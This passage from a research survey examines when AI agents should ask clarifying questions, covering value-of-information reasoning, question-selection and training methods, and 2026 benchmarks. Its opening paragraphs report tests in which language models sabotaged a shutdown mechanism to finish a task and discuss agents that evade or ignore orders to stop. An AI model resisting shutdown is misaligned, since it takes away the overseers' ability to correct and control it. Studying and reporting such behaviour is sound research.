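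Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar position from decision theory. An agent that maximizes expected utility will evade a shutdown if evading it scores highest. They propose ranking a shutdown instruction above all tasks, so that no amount of success at a task could outweigh it. The ranking has to depend on what the human says, because an agent that always preferred to be off would have a reason to get someone to press the shutdown button, and one that always preferred to stay on would have a reason to stop anyone from pressing it.

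In tests by Schlatter and others, language models including GPT-5 and Grok 4 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. These tests don't contradict Theorem 1, which applies only to agents that try to maximize a human's utility and learn about it from the human's decisions. But they suggest that the theorem has little bearing on many existing systems. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that getting an AI agent to optimize a human's utility is itself a difficult open problem.

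One objection to unconditional deference is that it wastes people's time. Nayebi's agent would ask about a lunch even if it were 99.9% sure that the user wanted it. Human attention is limited, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats when to use it as a separate problem, without assuming that the agent is uncertain about human preferences. In the file-deletion game, an agent that always waits and says nothing scores 1 instead of 7/4. Nayebi's agent could score 2 by truthfully describing the code, but in more complicated cases it may not be able to explain everything it knows.

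Deference doesn't guarantee good results either. Nayebi proves that an agent can be fully corrigible and still do harm on average, or do good on average without being corrigible. To show that his own agent is beneficial, he has to assume that the human stops it whenever its action would be worse than shutting down, a condition the toddler in the driverless car wouldn't meet.

A separate priority also has to work despite errors in its design. Nayebi proves an upper bound on the agent's probability of failure that rises in proportion to the errors in its five learned utilities. This doesn't eliminate Carey's problem, but it does reduce it, because recognizing whether an agent waited for permission is probably much easier than specifying everything a person values.

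Treating asking for permission and obeying an order to stop as separate decisions makes the disagreement easier to resolve. Expected utility is a sensible guide to when to ask, because every question loses some utility and most mistakes are small. Obeying an order to stop loses utility only when the order is a mistake. In the calendar example, if a user mistakenly stops 1% of the meetings they want, always obeying loses 0.008 per wanted meeting. In Carey's example, a robot that could ignore orders to stop lowered the average result by 2.5, when the best possible outcome was worth only 2.

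LookOut already worked roughly this way. It used probabilities to decide whether to offer help or fill in an appointment, but the user could always dismiss it. This was easy to arrange because the program could only edit a calendar. A more capable agent would also need a rule about whose orders to follow. Milli and colleagues say that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

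## How do language-model agents decide whether to ask?

A language-model agent may delete files, book flights or put a bowl in a microwave, so its mistakes can do far more harm than an unwanted calendar entry. A few recent agents calculate the value of a question from the stakes and the burden of asking. Most published methods are simpler, and have the agent ask when its confidence is low, choose questions by expected information gain, or learn to ask from the outcomes of training conversations.

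### Two questions about a folder

Suppose a user tells an agent to tidy a project folder, and the agent is 95% sure that it is allowed to delete some old files. A correct deletion gains 10, a wrong one loses 100, and leaving the files alone scores 0. Deleting them without asking has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. If the agent asks first and the user answers truthfully, it deletes the files only when it should, which raises the expected utility to 9.5. The answer is therefore worth 5, and the agent should ask unless the question itself lowers utility by more than 5.

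The agent could also ask which of two fonts the user prefers. It has no idea which, but nothing in the task depends on the font, so the answer is worth 0.

An agent that asks only when it is less than 90% sure will delete the files without asking. An agent that picks the question with the highest expected information gain will ask about the font, because that question carries 1 bit, the information in an evenly balanced yes-or-no answer, while the question about the files carries 0.29 bits. A trained agent will do whatever its training rewarded.

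| | Chance of a mistake | Whether the answer would change the action | Harm from a mistake | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Used | Ignored | Fixed by the threshold | Fixed by the threshold |
| Expected information gain | Used | Ignored | Ignored | Usually just a limit on questions |
| Training on later turns | Learned | Learned | Only if the training score includes it | Only if the training score includes it |

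### Asking when confidence is low

The simplest method is to have the model judge whether a request is ambiguous. *CLAM* (2022) does this by putting a few labeled examples in the model's instructions. The model then asks for clarification only when it judges a question ambiguous. This made its answers to ambiguous questions significantly more accurate without affecting its answers to clear ones.

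A model can also be unsure because it lacks knowledge, and then asking the user what they meant won't help. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, tried to separate doubt about what the user meant from doubt about the facts. Their method has the model write a clarifying question and then answer it ten times as the user. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing. When someone asked how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, 80% of the simulated answers meant awards won and 20% meant nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. If all the answers had meant the same thing, the entropy would have been zero, and any remaining doubt would have been about the facts.

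Zhang and Choi ranked requests by entropy and let the system ask about a fixed share of them, rather than setting a threshold, because how often to ask depends on the domain and the user's preferences. Whoever chooses the share has to weigh the stakes and the burden of asking. When the system could ask about 10% of requests, it achieved between 6% and 24% of the improvement that came from clarifying all of them, depending on the model and task. Choosing requests at random would have achieved 10%, so entropy was usually a useful but weak signal for the models of 2023.

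Robots need a more dependable rule. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner called KnowNo, which sets its threshold with a statistical method called conformal prediction. If the robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, the language model lists four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.

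To set the threshold, the researchers collected 400 situations in which they knew the right option and looked at the probability the model had given it. They chose a threshold that the right option would pass in, say, 85% of situations. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option above the threshold. If only one is left, it acts, and otherwise it asks a person to choose. The success rate holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because the robot then asks more often. But it holds only if new situations resemble the 400 examples and people answer correctly.

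In an office kitchen, a robot with a target success rate of 85% chose the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of cases. With a simpler rule that Ren and colleagues adjusted to the same success rate, it asked in 81% of cases. Without any help, the robot was right 62% of the time.

However, all failures count equally against the target. Choosing the metal bowl, which could have damaged the microwave or started a fire, counts the same as bringing someone the wrong soda.

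By Horvitz's calculation, an agent should ask instead of acting when its confidence is below 1 − c/U, where c is the utility lost by asking and U is the utility lost by acting wrongly. A fixed confidence threshold is therefore exactly right for only one ratio of c to U. A 90% threshold is right if a mistake is ten times as bad as a question. In the folder example, a wrong deletion lowers utility by 100, so if a question lowers it by 1, the threshold should be 99%. With a 90% threshold, an agent that is 90.5% sure will delete the files, although deleting them has an expected utility of −0.45, which is worse than doing nothing.

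Dong and colleagues object that people have to retune the threshold for each task and each penalty for asking. This matters less for an agent with one narrow job, such as answering trivia questions, where most mistakes are about equally bad. For such an agent, a threshold takes little work to use and may lose very little performance.

### Choosing questions by expected information gain

A threshold tells an agent when to ask but not what to ask. Expected information gain compares questions by how much their answers would reduce the agent's uncertainty:

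EIG(q) = H(b) − Σ P(y | q) · H(b after y)

Here b is the agent's belief about what the user wants, the sum runs over the possible answers y, and H is entropy, −Σ P log₂ P. For a yes-or-no question that the user answers truthfully, the formula simplifies to −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the probability of yes. The result is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0.29 bits when p is 0.95.

The information gain formula doesn't include utilities, so the question about the files would still carry 0.29 bits if a wrong deletion lost 100,000 instead of 100. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticize information gain for ignoring both utilities and how hard each question is to answer.

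Leaving out utilities also means that nobody has to specify them. Information gain can still safely rule out questions whose answers cannot change the agent's beliefs, since those answers cannot change its decision either. If the task is to report probabilities, and the score is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the truth, information gain equals the value of information.

Information gain can also do better than a calculation that values questions one at a time. In Boutilier's ring of six outcomes, every question had a one-step value of zero. But asking whether the user likes a particular outcome yields an average of 0.92 bits of information, so an agent that follows information gain would ask and go on to find the right pair.

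Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty of Thoughts*, look further ahead. Their method has a language model simulate possible futures and their likelihoods, gives each future a reward based on information gain, and carries the rewards back to choose the next question. They designed it for problems such as medical diagnosis and troubleshooting, where most of the work is finding the cause. Information gain is a reasonable stand-in for utility in such problems, although it doesn't reflect that missing a heart attack is worse than missing a cold.

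### Good questions and bad shots in Battleship

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, tested how much good questions help. In their version of Battleship, a Captain hunts for ships hidden on an 8 × 8 board. Before each shot, the Captain can put a yes-or-no question to a Spotter who sees the whole board. The Captain has at most 15 questions and 40 shots.

To choose a question, the language model proposes up to ten candidates and translates each into a short computer program. The system runs each program on many possible boards that fit what the Captain knows so far and calculates the share that give a yes. Because the Spotter sometimes makes mistakes, the system assumes one answer in ten is wrong, which limits the expected information from any question to 0.53 bits.

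Choosing questions this way cut the share of useless questions asked by Llama-4-Scout, a small model from Meta, from 18.5% to 0.2%. But it raised the targeting scores of Llama-4-Scout and the larger GPT-4o by only 0.02 to 0.03. The targeting score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the accuracy of a model's shots with the share of ship squares it hit. Grand and colleagues suggest that weaker models may not be able to turn information into accurate shots.

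The problem in Battleship was different from the one with the font question. The models got relevant answers but didn't act on them, so even an excellent question could fail to help.

Grand and colleagues fixed this by having the system calculate which square was most likely to contain a ship. They also added a rule for deciding whether to ask. The system estimates the chance that its next shot will hit after asking the question, multiplies it by 0.95, and asks if the result is higher than the chance of a hit now. If the best shot has a 50% chance, the question has to raise it to about 53%. This rule is a one-step value-of-information calculation in which a hit is the utility and the 5% discount penalizes asking.

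With all three changes, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76, compared with 0.72 for GPT-5 alone. It beat human players in 82% of simulated match-ups and GPT-5 in 67%, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. It also stopped using up its questions at the start of the game.

The system still uses information gain to pick the question because looking only at the next shot ignores how the answer helps with later ones. Suppose one ship square is left and it could be in any of eight places. Asking whether it is in a particular half of them gains 1 bit of information, and asking about a single square gains 0.54 bits. With truthful answers, either question raises the chance that the next shot hits from 12.5% to 25%. But the Captain then needs an average of 2.5 shots to find the ship after the first question and 3.6 after the second, so information gain is the better guide here.

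The approach depends on listing possible boards and checking each question against them. For a request such as "tidy my folder", someone would first have to supply or learn a model of everything the user might mean.

### One training loop from start to finish

The third approach is to train the model to ask, without having it calculate anything when it decides. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) used 550 everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, and 110 invented people, including June, who is struggling to keep a small bistro in Brooklyn open. Each round of training has five steps.

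1. GPT-4 reads a request and a description of the person making it, then writes an ideal response.
2. The model in training sees only the request. It holds ten conversations with a simulated user, another language model that plays the person, and asks up to three questions in each.
3. The original, untrained model calculates how probable the ideal response is after each conversation. The program keeps the conversation that makes it most probable.
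4. The model in training writes its own final response to that conversation.
5. The researchers train a fresh copy of the original model on the chosen questions and the final response, but not on the simulated user's answers. The new model starts the next round with different requests and people.

After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's in 72% of cases. When other language models simulated the users, the best results were 65% and 62%, so part of what the model learned was specific to the simulated user it trained with.

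Without the fourth step, the model learned to ask questions but lost the ability to answer requests. When Andukuri and colleagues trained it on GPT-4's ideal responses instead, it made up facts about the user, because those responses contained details that never came up in the conversation.

Nothing in this loop penalizes asking a question. The program also ended conversations at random after one, two or three turns, so the model learned what to ask but not when to stop. The score is close to information gain, since it measures how much a conversation helps predict the ideal response. The score would rule out the question about the font, but it would not distinguish a fatal mistake from a trivial one.

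### Learning when a question is worth it

Rating single replies creates a bias against clarifying questions. To avoid it, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, rated replies after simulating the rest of the conversation. Several simulated users make the same request but expect different answers. Each responds to the model's clarifying question, and the model then answers. The question's score is the share of users who get the answer they expected. A direct answer is scored the same way and is preferred in a tie.

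The tie rule gives asking only a tiny penalty. If a direct answer satisfies nine users out of ten and a question satisfies all ten, asking still ranks higher, even though nine users had to answer a question that helped only the tenth.

Llama 2 scored about 21 out of 100 on F1, a measure of how well answers match the expected ones, when it never asked a clarifying question. When it always asked, it scored 28 after learning from ratings of single replies and 33 after learning from later turns. Some of this gain may come from the simulated users, who knew the answer they wanted. Zhang and colleagues removed replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still hint at it. Scores also rose from 25 to 38 on questions with only one correct answer, and a real person asking a factual question usually can't give such hints.

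Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to choose between asking and answering, but their method taught it much more about what to ask than about when to ask. The model asked 56% of the time and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when it asked at random equally often. Its choices agreed with human judgments of which questions were ambiguous 54% of the time, compared with 52% for random choices.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, gave questions an explicit cost. They score a whole conversation by

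R = task score − min(λ · tokens, 1) + interactivity

where tokens are the pieces of words that the user has to read and write, λ sets how much each one costs, and another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. To score a single reply, the system simulates the next few turns with a language model playing the user and averages the results.

This reward covers more of the expected-utility comparison than the other training methods do. But the penalty stops growing once it reaches 1, after which more questions add no further penalty. The interactivity term also rewards lively conversation for its own sake, so a question can raise the reward even if its answer changes nothing.

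The trained model did on average 18.5% better on tasks, in relative terms, than the better of two untrained versions. In mathematics, for instance, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with one of three assistants. People who worked with the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those who worked with the original and spent 10.4% less time. People who worked with a version that was only instructed to ask questions took longer than those who worked with the original, and one participant complained that it kept repeating its questions.

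This is the best evidence from real people for any of these training methods, but it doesn't show whether the model asked the right number of questions. Participants had to continue for at least eight turns, even if they wanted to stop sooner.

In a separate test on questions about short texts, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions and 28% of clear ones. The original model asked on 16% of ambiguous questions and 10% of clear ones. Training made the model better at telling the two apart, but it also led the model to ask more often when there was no need.

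### CIGAsk's three rewards

The most recent of these methods rewards a model separately for asking at the right time and for asking something useful. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, call it CIGAsk. Their main test uses questions about financial tables, such as a request for a company's loss that doesn't specify the year. The model can think, ask or answer, and its reward has three parts:

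- a score from 0 to 1 for the final answer
- 0.3 times the information gained from each of the user's replies
- a bonus of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and a penalty of 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one

Li and colleagues measure the information in a reply by how much it changes the log-probability that a frozen copy of the model assigns to the correct answer. The reply to "Could you provide more context?" tends to barely change this probability, while the reply to "Which period are you asking about?" can change it a lot. When they used the model being trained instead of a frozen copy, the measure shifted as the model changed, and results were much worse.

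A version with 7 billion parameters scored 0.795 for its answers, compared with 0.581 for a model that only imitated example conversations and never asked questions. It asked clarifying questions for 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. Without the bonus and penalty, it asked for only 17% of ambiguous requests. Without the reward for information, it still asked for 76%, but its answers after asking were less accurate.

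Only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. At those rates, roughly 60% of the model's questions would be about requests that were already clear. The same training worked better on Google's Gemma 2 model, which asked for clarification on about 81% of ambiguous requests and 3% of clear ones, so only about one question in six would be unnecessary.

The penalty for a needless question is always 0.3, however much harm a mistake would do. Suppose CIGAsk's training included the folder example, scoring a correct choice as 1 and a wrong one as 0, which leaves out the example's loss of 100. Asking raises the expected answer score from 0.95 to 1. If the frozen copy is also 95% sure that deletion is allowed, the reward for information adds about 0.04 on average, so the total gain from asking is about 0.09 before the method rescales its rewards. The 0.3 penalty outweighs this gain if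 an annotator has marked the request as clear, so the model learns to delete the files without asking. It learns to ask only if the annotator has marked the request as ambiguous.

Developers could include that loss in the score for the final answer. Training can also account for drawbacks of asking that nobody has specified. If people abandon an assistant that asks too much, a model that learns from completed tasks will tend to ask less, without anyone estimating how annoying a question is. This works only if the users in training get annoyed. All four training methods used simulated users, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user was cooperative and that they have not tested the method with human replies.

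## Do current agents ask for the information that matters?

Several tests published in 2026 come close to measuring whether agents ask only when the answer is worth the interruption. Agents often guessed when they should have asked, and in the most careful test they found decisive facts only slightly more often than irrelevant ones.

### Working out which facts matter

To judge an agent's questions, researchers have to know how much the answers are worth. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses planning problems, where a computer can calculate that value. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 tasks, such as routing vans, rostering nurses and scheduling metro crews. The agent gets a request and some records, while an "operator" knows facts that appear in neither.

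In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles. The records say vehicle 1 can stay out until 11:40, but the operator knows that it must be back by 10:00 today, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't change the best plan. Tang and colleagues call such a harmless fact a twin. Of the benchmark's 235 hidden facts, 131 matter to an agent that knows all the others, and 95 are twins.

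Each plan has a loss, which is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. The regret of not knowing a fact is

Δ = min over plans x of max{ loss of x if the fact is false, loss of x if the fact is true }

The regret is the worst-case loss of the safest plan. For vehicle 1's early return alone, the regret is 0.353, because a plan that allows for an early return is 35.3% longer than necessary if the vehicle can stay out.

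Regret leaves out probabilities, so it isn't quite the value of information. Suppose the agent thinks the early return has probability p. Ignoring that possibility has an expected loss of p, and planning for it has an expected loss of 0.353(1 − p). A truthful answer is worth the smaller of these losses, which is 0.18 if p is 0.5 but only 0.01 if p is 0.01. Both regret and the value of information are zero if the same plan is best whether or not a fact is true.

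Information that lowers the best possible payoff isn't worth asking for if it doesn't change the best decision. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend. The agent should instead ask for the true price of maltose, which does change it.

### What the agents found out

Tang and colleagues tested four models with a simulated operator. The table shows the information each model obtained before submitting its first plan, and how often that plan was impossible to carry out.

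| Model | Questions per task | Decisive facts learned | Twins learned | Impossible first plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% |

GLM hardly asked anything. The other models learned 39–52% of the decisive facts and 32–41% of the twins. When the models received every fact at the start, only 5–28% of their plans were impossible, so poor planning doesn't explain most of the failures. GPT-6.1 Sol's average loss was 0.03 with all the facts and 0.60 when it had to ask for them.

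The agents could get up to 15 replies from the operator without penalty, and they knew that their first plan would count. Three of the four still used less than half of this allowance on average. This is a clear mistake by the value-of-information standard, since an answer without a penalty can't lower the expected score of an agent that uses it properly.

Asking more questions would not have been enough, though. On 17 larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the decisive facts and 39% of the twins. An agent facing dozens of flights or work orders has to calculate which could disrupt its plan, and the models showed little sign of doing so.

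The comparison with twins is a little unfair to the agents. Vehicle 2's return time turned out not to matter, but the agent couldn't know in advance that the answer would be 10:40 rather than, say, 9:30. Asking may have been sensible, so even an ideal agent would uncover some twins. Tang and colleagues suggest building an agent that chooses questions by regret, which would better show how much agents could improve.

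The operator also refused general questions such as "any other constraints?", because a single such question could have revealed everything. With a real dispatcher, a general question might be the best one to ask.

These are the most recent results, but three of the four models are "Flash" versions, built for speed and low cost, and none of the four is from Anthropic. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

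### People give less away than simulated users

Before testing the four models, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks. Participants saw the hidden facts, answered DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's questions in their own words, and accepted or rejected its plans. The researchers compared the participants with a default simulated user, which had only the facts and the rules for answering.

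After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the simulated user's replies. People often just said the plan was wrong. Their replies were also about a third shorter than the simulated user's.

But people were not always less helpful. The agent's first plan was impossible in 33% of sessions with people, compared with 48% of runs with the simulated user. After revisions, these figures fell to about 8% and 6%. The final results may have been so close because an agent can recover from an unhelpful rejection by asking a follow-up question or trying another plan.

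The participants were not experts, and the app told them whether each plan would work. A busy dispatcher who lacked that help might approve a bad plan, or reject a plan without knowing why.

Tang and colleagues used the sessions to build the simulated operator for their main test. This operator withheld the correcting fact 48% of the time. Switching between it and the default operator raised some of DeepSeek's scores and lowered others. With either operator, more than half of DeepSeek's first plans on 24 tasks were impossible, compared with one or two of the 24 when the operator volunteered everything at the start. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on which simulated operator the researchers chose.

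Other benchmarks may be more sensitive to this choice. The simulated user in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) replies with exactly the information that the researchers removed from the task. The one used by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues answers strictly from the true meaning of the request. Such simulated users make a question look more valuable than it would be with a person who only replies "no, that's wrong". An agent trained with these simulated users may also learn to submit a guess and wait for the correction.

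The benchmarks are still useful for detecting when an agent fails to ask for a decisive fact, because real users won't fix that problem if a perfectly cooperative user doesn't. They are less reliable for estimating how much an agent's questions will help in practice.

### Gaps that ruin a task and gaps that don't

Ask2Decide calculates the worth of each fact, which is possible only when a solver can check the plan. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this worth by experiment in *LHAW*, using ordinary office and programming tasks. They took tasks that agents could at least partly complete and removed pieces of the instructions. For example, an instruction to color a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue became an instruction to change their color. They then ran agents several times on each altered task and called the gap "outcome-critical" if the agents always failed, "divergent" if the results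 varied, and "benign" if the agents always succeeded.

The benchmark has 285 altered tasks from three existing collections. Pu and colleagues tested five models: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on tasks from one of these collections, MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools.

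| Type of gap | Tasks | Could not ask | Could ask a simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 50 | 14% | 70% |
| Divergent | 30 | 73% | 77% |
| Benign | 20 | 90% | 100% |

Most of the benefit of asking came from the outcome-critical gaps, so an ideal agent would save most of its questions for those. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts on MCP-Atlas, although a fifth of the gaps were benign. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, asked too little on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. It asked in only 11% of attempts, and being able to ask did not improve its overall success rate of 79%. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts there, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%.

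Pu and colleagues compare models by the improvement per question, which favors those that ask rarely. On a set of simulated office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro improved the most per question, but it asked in only 18% of attempts and its success rate rose by just 4.8 points. GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of attempts and gained 6.5 points. A high average can mean that an agent stopped too early. An agent should ask another question if the expected benefit outweighs the burden on the user of answering it.

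In another experiment, they varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. When told that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a failure, it asked 124 questions over 300 attempts, and its average progress on the tasks was 16.7 points higher than when it couldn't ask. With no description of the user, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When told that the user was a supervisor sitting beside it, waiting to help, it asked 266 and gained 25.6.

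The first 62 extra questions added 6.6 points, while the next 80 added 2.3. Returns seem to diminish quickly, though the exact figures may not mean much because they come from one model on one set of tasks. Sonnet also asked least about benign gaps when the user was busy and most about outcome-critical gaps when the user was waiting. An agent that weighed the value of an answer against the burden of interrupting the user would behave this way, but Sonnet may just have followed the instructions about whom to interrupt.

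Pu and colleagues accept the value-of-information standard in principle, but they measure a question's value and cost separately and leave combining them to future work. LHAW can therefore show that a question helped, but not whether it was worth the interruption.

### Searching or guessing instead of asking

Agents that can look things up should do that before asking the user, because searching doesn't disturb anyone, but some facts are known only to the user. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, tested whether agents notice when searching can't resolve their uncertainty. Their benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese, with 463 ambiguous points. For instance, a description might fit several people, or the answer might depend on which year the user means. If the agent asks a suitable question, a simulated user gives it a clue.

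None of the 11 models answered half the questions correctly. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro did best with 43.1%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 40.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 39.8%. With the ambiguities removed, Doubao got 71.4% and Gemini 81.0%. Qwen3.6-Max came last at 12.3%. Nearly 95% of its clarifying questions were good, but it asked only 0.07 per task.

Agents got past an ambiguous point 93.4% of the time when they searched and then asked, 56.5% when they guessed directly, and 51.9% when they searched repeatedly and then guessed. At a 56.5% success rate, an agent would get through three ambiguous points in a row only 18% of the time.

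Tao and colleagues conclude that repeated searching is often worse than guessing. This is less certain than it sounds, because the agents chose when to search and probably searched more at the harder points, where any guess was more likely to be wrong. The advantage of asking is much larger and appeared in all nine models the researchers compared this way, although the clues had been written to resolve the ambiguity.

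Telling the models to watch for ambiguity helped them notice it but raised their average accuracy only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in programming and database tasks. Each task has three to five gaps or contradictions, and the agent has to resolve all of them to pass. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 75–89% of the tasks when they had all the information and 4–24% when they had to decide what to ask.

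These scores drop steeply because the agent must resolve every gap. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks, where its questions covered 61% of the gaps. An agent that independently found each of four gaps with that probability would find them all only 14% of the time. Claude also needed to explore the database before asking. With only the written request, it found 11% of the gaps, so an agent required to ask all its questions before starting would miss most of them.

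Models that interpret images also fail to ask for help. *ProactiveBench* (2026) requires them to ask the user for something, such as moving an object that blocks the view. Accuracy on one set of images fell from 98.3% with the objects visible to 8.2% with them hidden, according to The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find*. Some of the 22 models seemed more willing to ask, but they were just as willing to choose a nonsensical request, such as rewinding the video when the task was to interpret a sketch. The models included GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and o4-mini, so newer ones may do better.

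### How often coding agents stop to ask

Benchmarks leave out information on purpose, so they can't show how often agents ask for clarification in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

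Anthropic used Claude to sort a sample of these stops by purpose. Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to collect test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), get a password or other access (12%), or get approval before acting (11%).

Asking more on harder tasks would usually maximize expected utility, since there is more to misunderstand and more work to lose. But Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and the data don't show what would have happened if Claude had continued.

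In 32% of the interruptions, people were supplying missing technical context or corrections. The agent might have prevented some of these by asking a question at the right time, but not the ones that followed a plain programming error.

Anthropic also estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Asking is less worthwhile when a mistake can be undone, as with LookOut's appointments, but an agent can still waste an hour building the wrong thing.

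### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. Taken literally, this would have Claude ask which of two fonts to use even when the choice makes no difference to the task. OpenAI (2025) comes closer to value-of-information reasoning in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. It tells the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask "as appropriate". Its example is an assistant that responds to "clean up my desktop" by deleting all the files.

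Neither rule specifies how much weight to give an interruption relative to a mistake. That may be reasonable for a general-purpose assistant, because the right balance varies so much between users and tasks, but it makes the rules hard to test. OpenAI has measured how well its models follow the Model Spec in text conversations and plans to add tests for agents, whose mistakes can do more damage.

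### Questions that make people think

All these tests treat a question as a way for the agent to learn something. In June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a different reason for asking. Semafor's *Jack Clark* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude's clarifying questions were "forcing a person to engage their brain more and claim some agency back". He was responding to the worry that relying on AI will weaken people's ability to think for themselves. He said chatbots might one day withhold an answer until users contribute their own ideas, although Anthropic had no plans for this.

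The value of information leaves out this benefit because it counts only improvements in the agent's decision. If an agent already knows what a student wants to argue in an essay, the value of information from asking is zero, even if answering would help the student think. Designers could include the benefit by subtracting it from the user's effort in answering. If the benefit were larger than the effort, the agent should ask even when it already knows the answer.

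Someone would still have to decide whose view of the benefit counts. Semafor doubts that users want more friction, and people usually delegate tasks to avoid thinking about them. The same student might welcome the questions when writing an essay but resent them when booking a train.

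## Does calculating the value of a question work better?

Language-model agents that calculate the value of a question usually do at least as well as agents with simpler rules, and they often ask less. The main evidence comes from two 2026 papers, one by Dong and colleagues and one by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues. In the same papers, however, one agent did worse than if it had never asked anything when questions carried a high penalty. Another did no better than a simple prompt until its designers changed how it represented its beliefs.

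### What the language model supplies

Lumière's designers needed experts to list what Excel users might want and how each goal would show in their behavior. A language model can draft such a list for almost any request. It can also estimate probabilities, simulate a user's reply, and rate how well an action would serve each goal. The two papers divide this work differently.

| Input | Dong and colleagues | Nguyen-Hien and colleagues |
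|---|---|---|
| What the user might want | A list given in advance, such as 15 diseases | The model proposes intentions in plain language |
| Probabilities | The model states them | The model rates how well each intention fits the conversation |
| The user's answers | The model picks from a short list, such as yes and no | The model writes a reply for each intention |
| Utility of acting | Set by the task, such as 10 for a correct diagnosis | The model scores a draft answer or plan against each intention |
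| Cost of asking | Set by the researchers, the same for every question | Set by the researchers, by message length or as a small fixed amount |

### Animals and diseases

The method of Dong and colleagues has five steps.

1. The model gives a probability for each possibility, and the program calculates the expected utility of the best action available now.
2. The model proposes a few questions, five at a time in the guessing games.
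3. For each question, the model predicts how a user would answer under each possibility. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities gives the chance of each answer.
4. The program adds each imagined answer to the conversation, gets new probabilities from the model, and recalculates the expected utility of the best action.
5. The program averages over the answers, then subtracts the utility of acting now and the cost of asking. If the best question has a positive result, the agent asks it. Otherwise it acts.

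Correctly identifying an animal is worth 1 and correctly identifying a disease is worth 10, so the agent should be willing to ask more questions before making a diagnosis.

In one game, an agent using this method had to identify an animal. It stopped after eight questions, when it was only 55% sure, and correctly guessed an alpaca. An agent with a 90% confidence threshold would have continued until the 17th question. In another game, which involved diagnosing a patient, the threshold agent would have stopped after nine questions, 90% sure of a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. The agent using this method continued to the 13th question and changed its diagnosis to constipation.

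Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. The agent had to identify one of 100 animals, diagnose one of 15 diseases using real conversations between doctors and patients, recommend one of three flights after seeing the user's five earlier choices, or buy a product on a simulated shopping site when the request left out details. They compared the method with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, prompting the model to ask when it needed to, and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. For the fixed number and the threshold, they tried several settings and kept the best, which gave those methods an advantage.

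The paper reports that the new method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In the flight task, for example, GPT-4.1 scored 0.36 with the new method after an average of 1.5 questions. It needed four questions to reach the same score when the number of questions was fixed.

### When questions are expensive

Dong and colleagues also varied the cost of asking for Gemini. The scores below combine ten animal games with one diagnosis.

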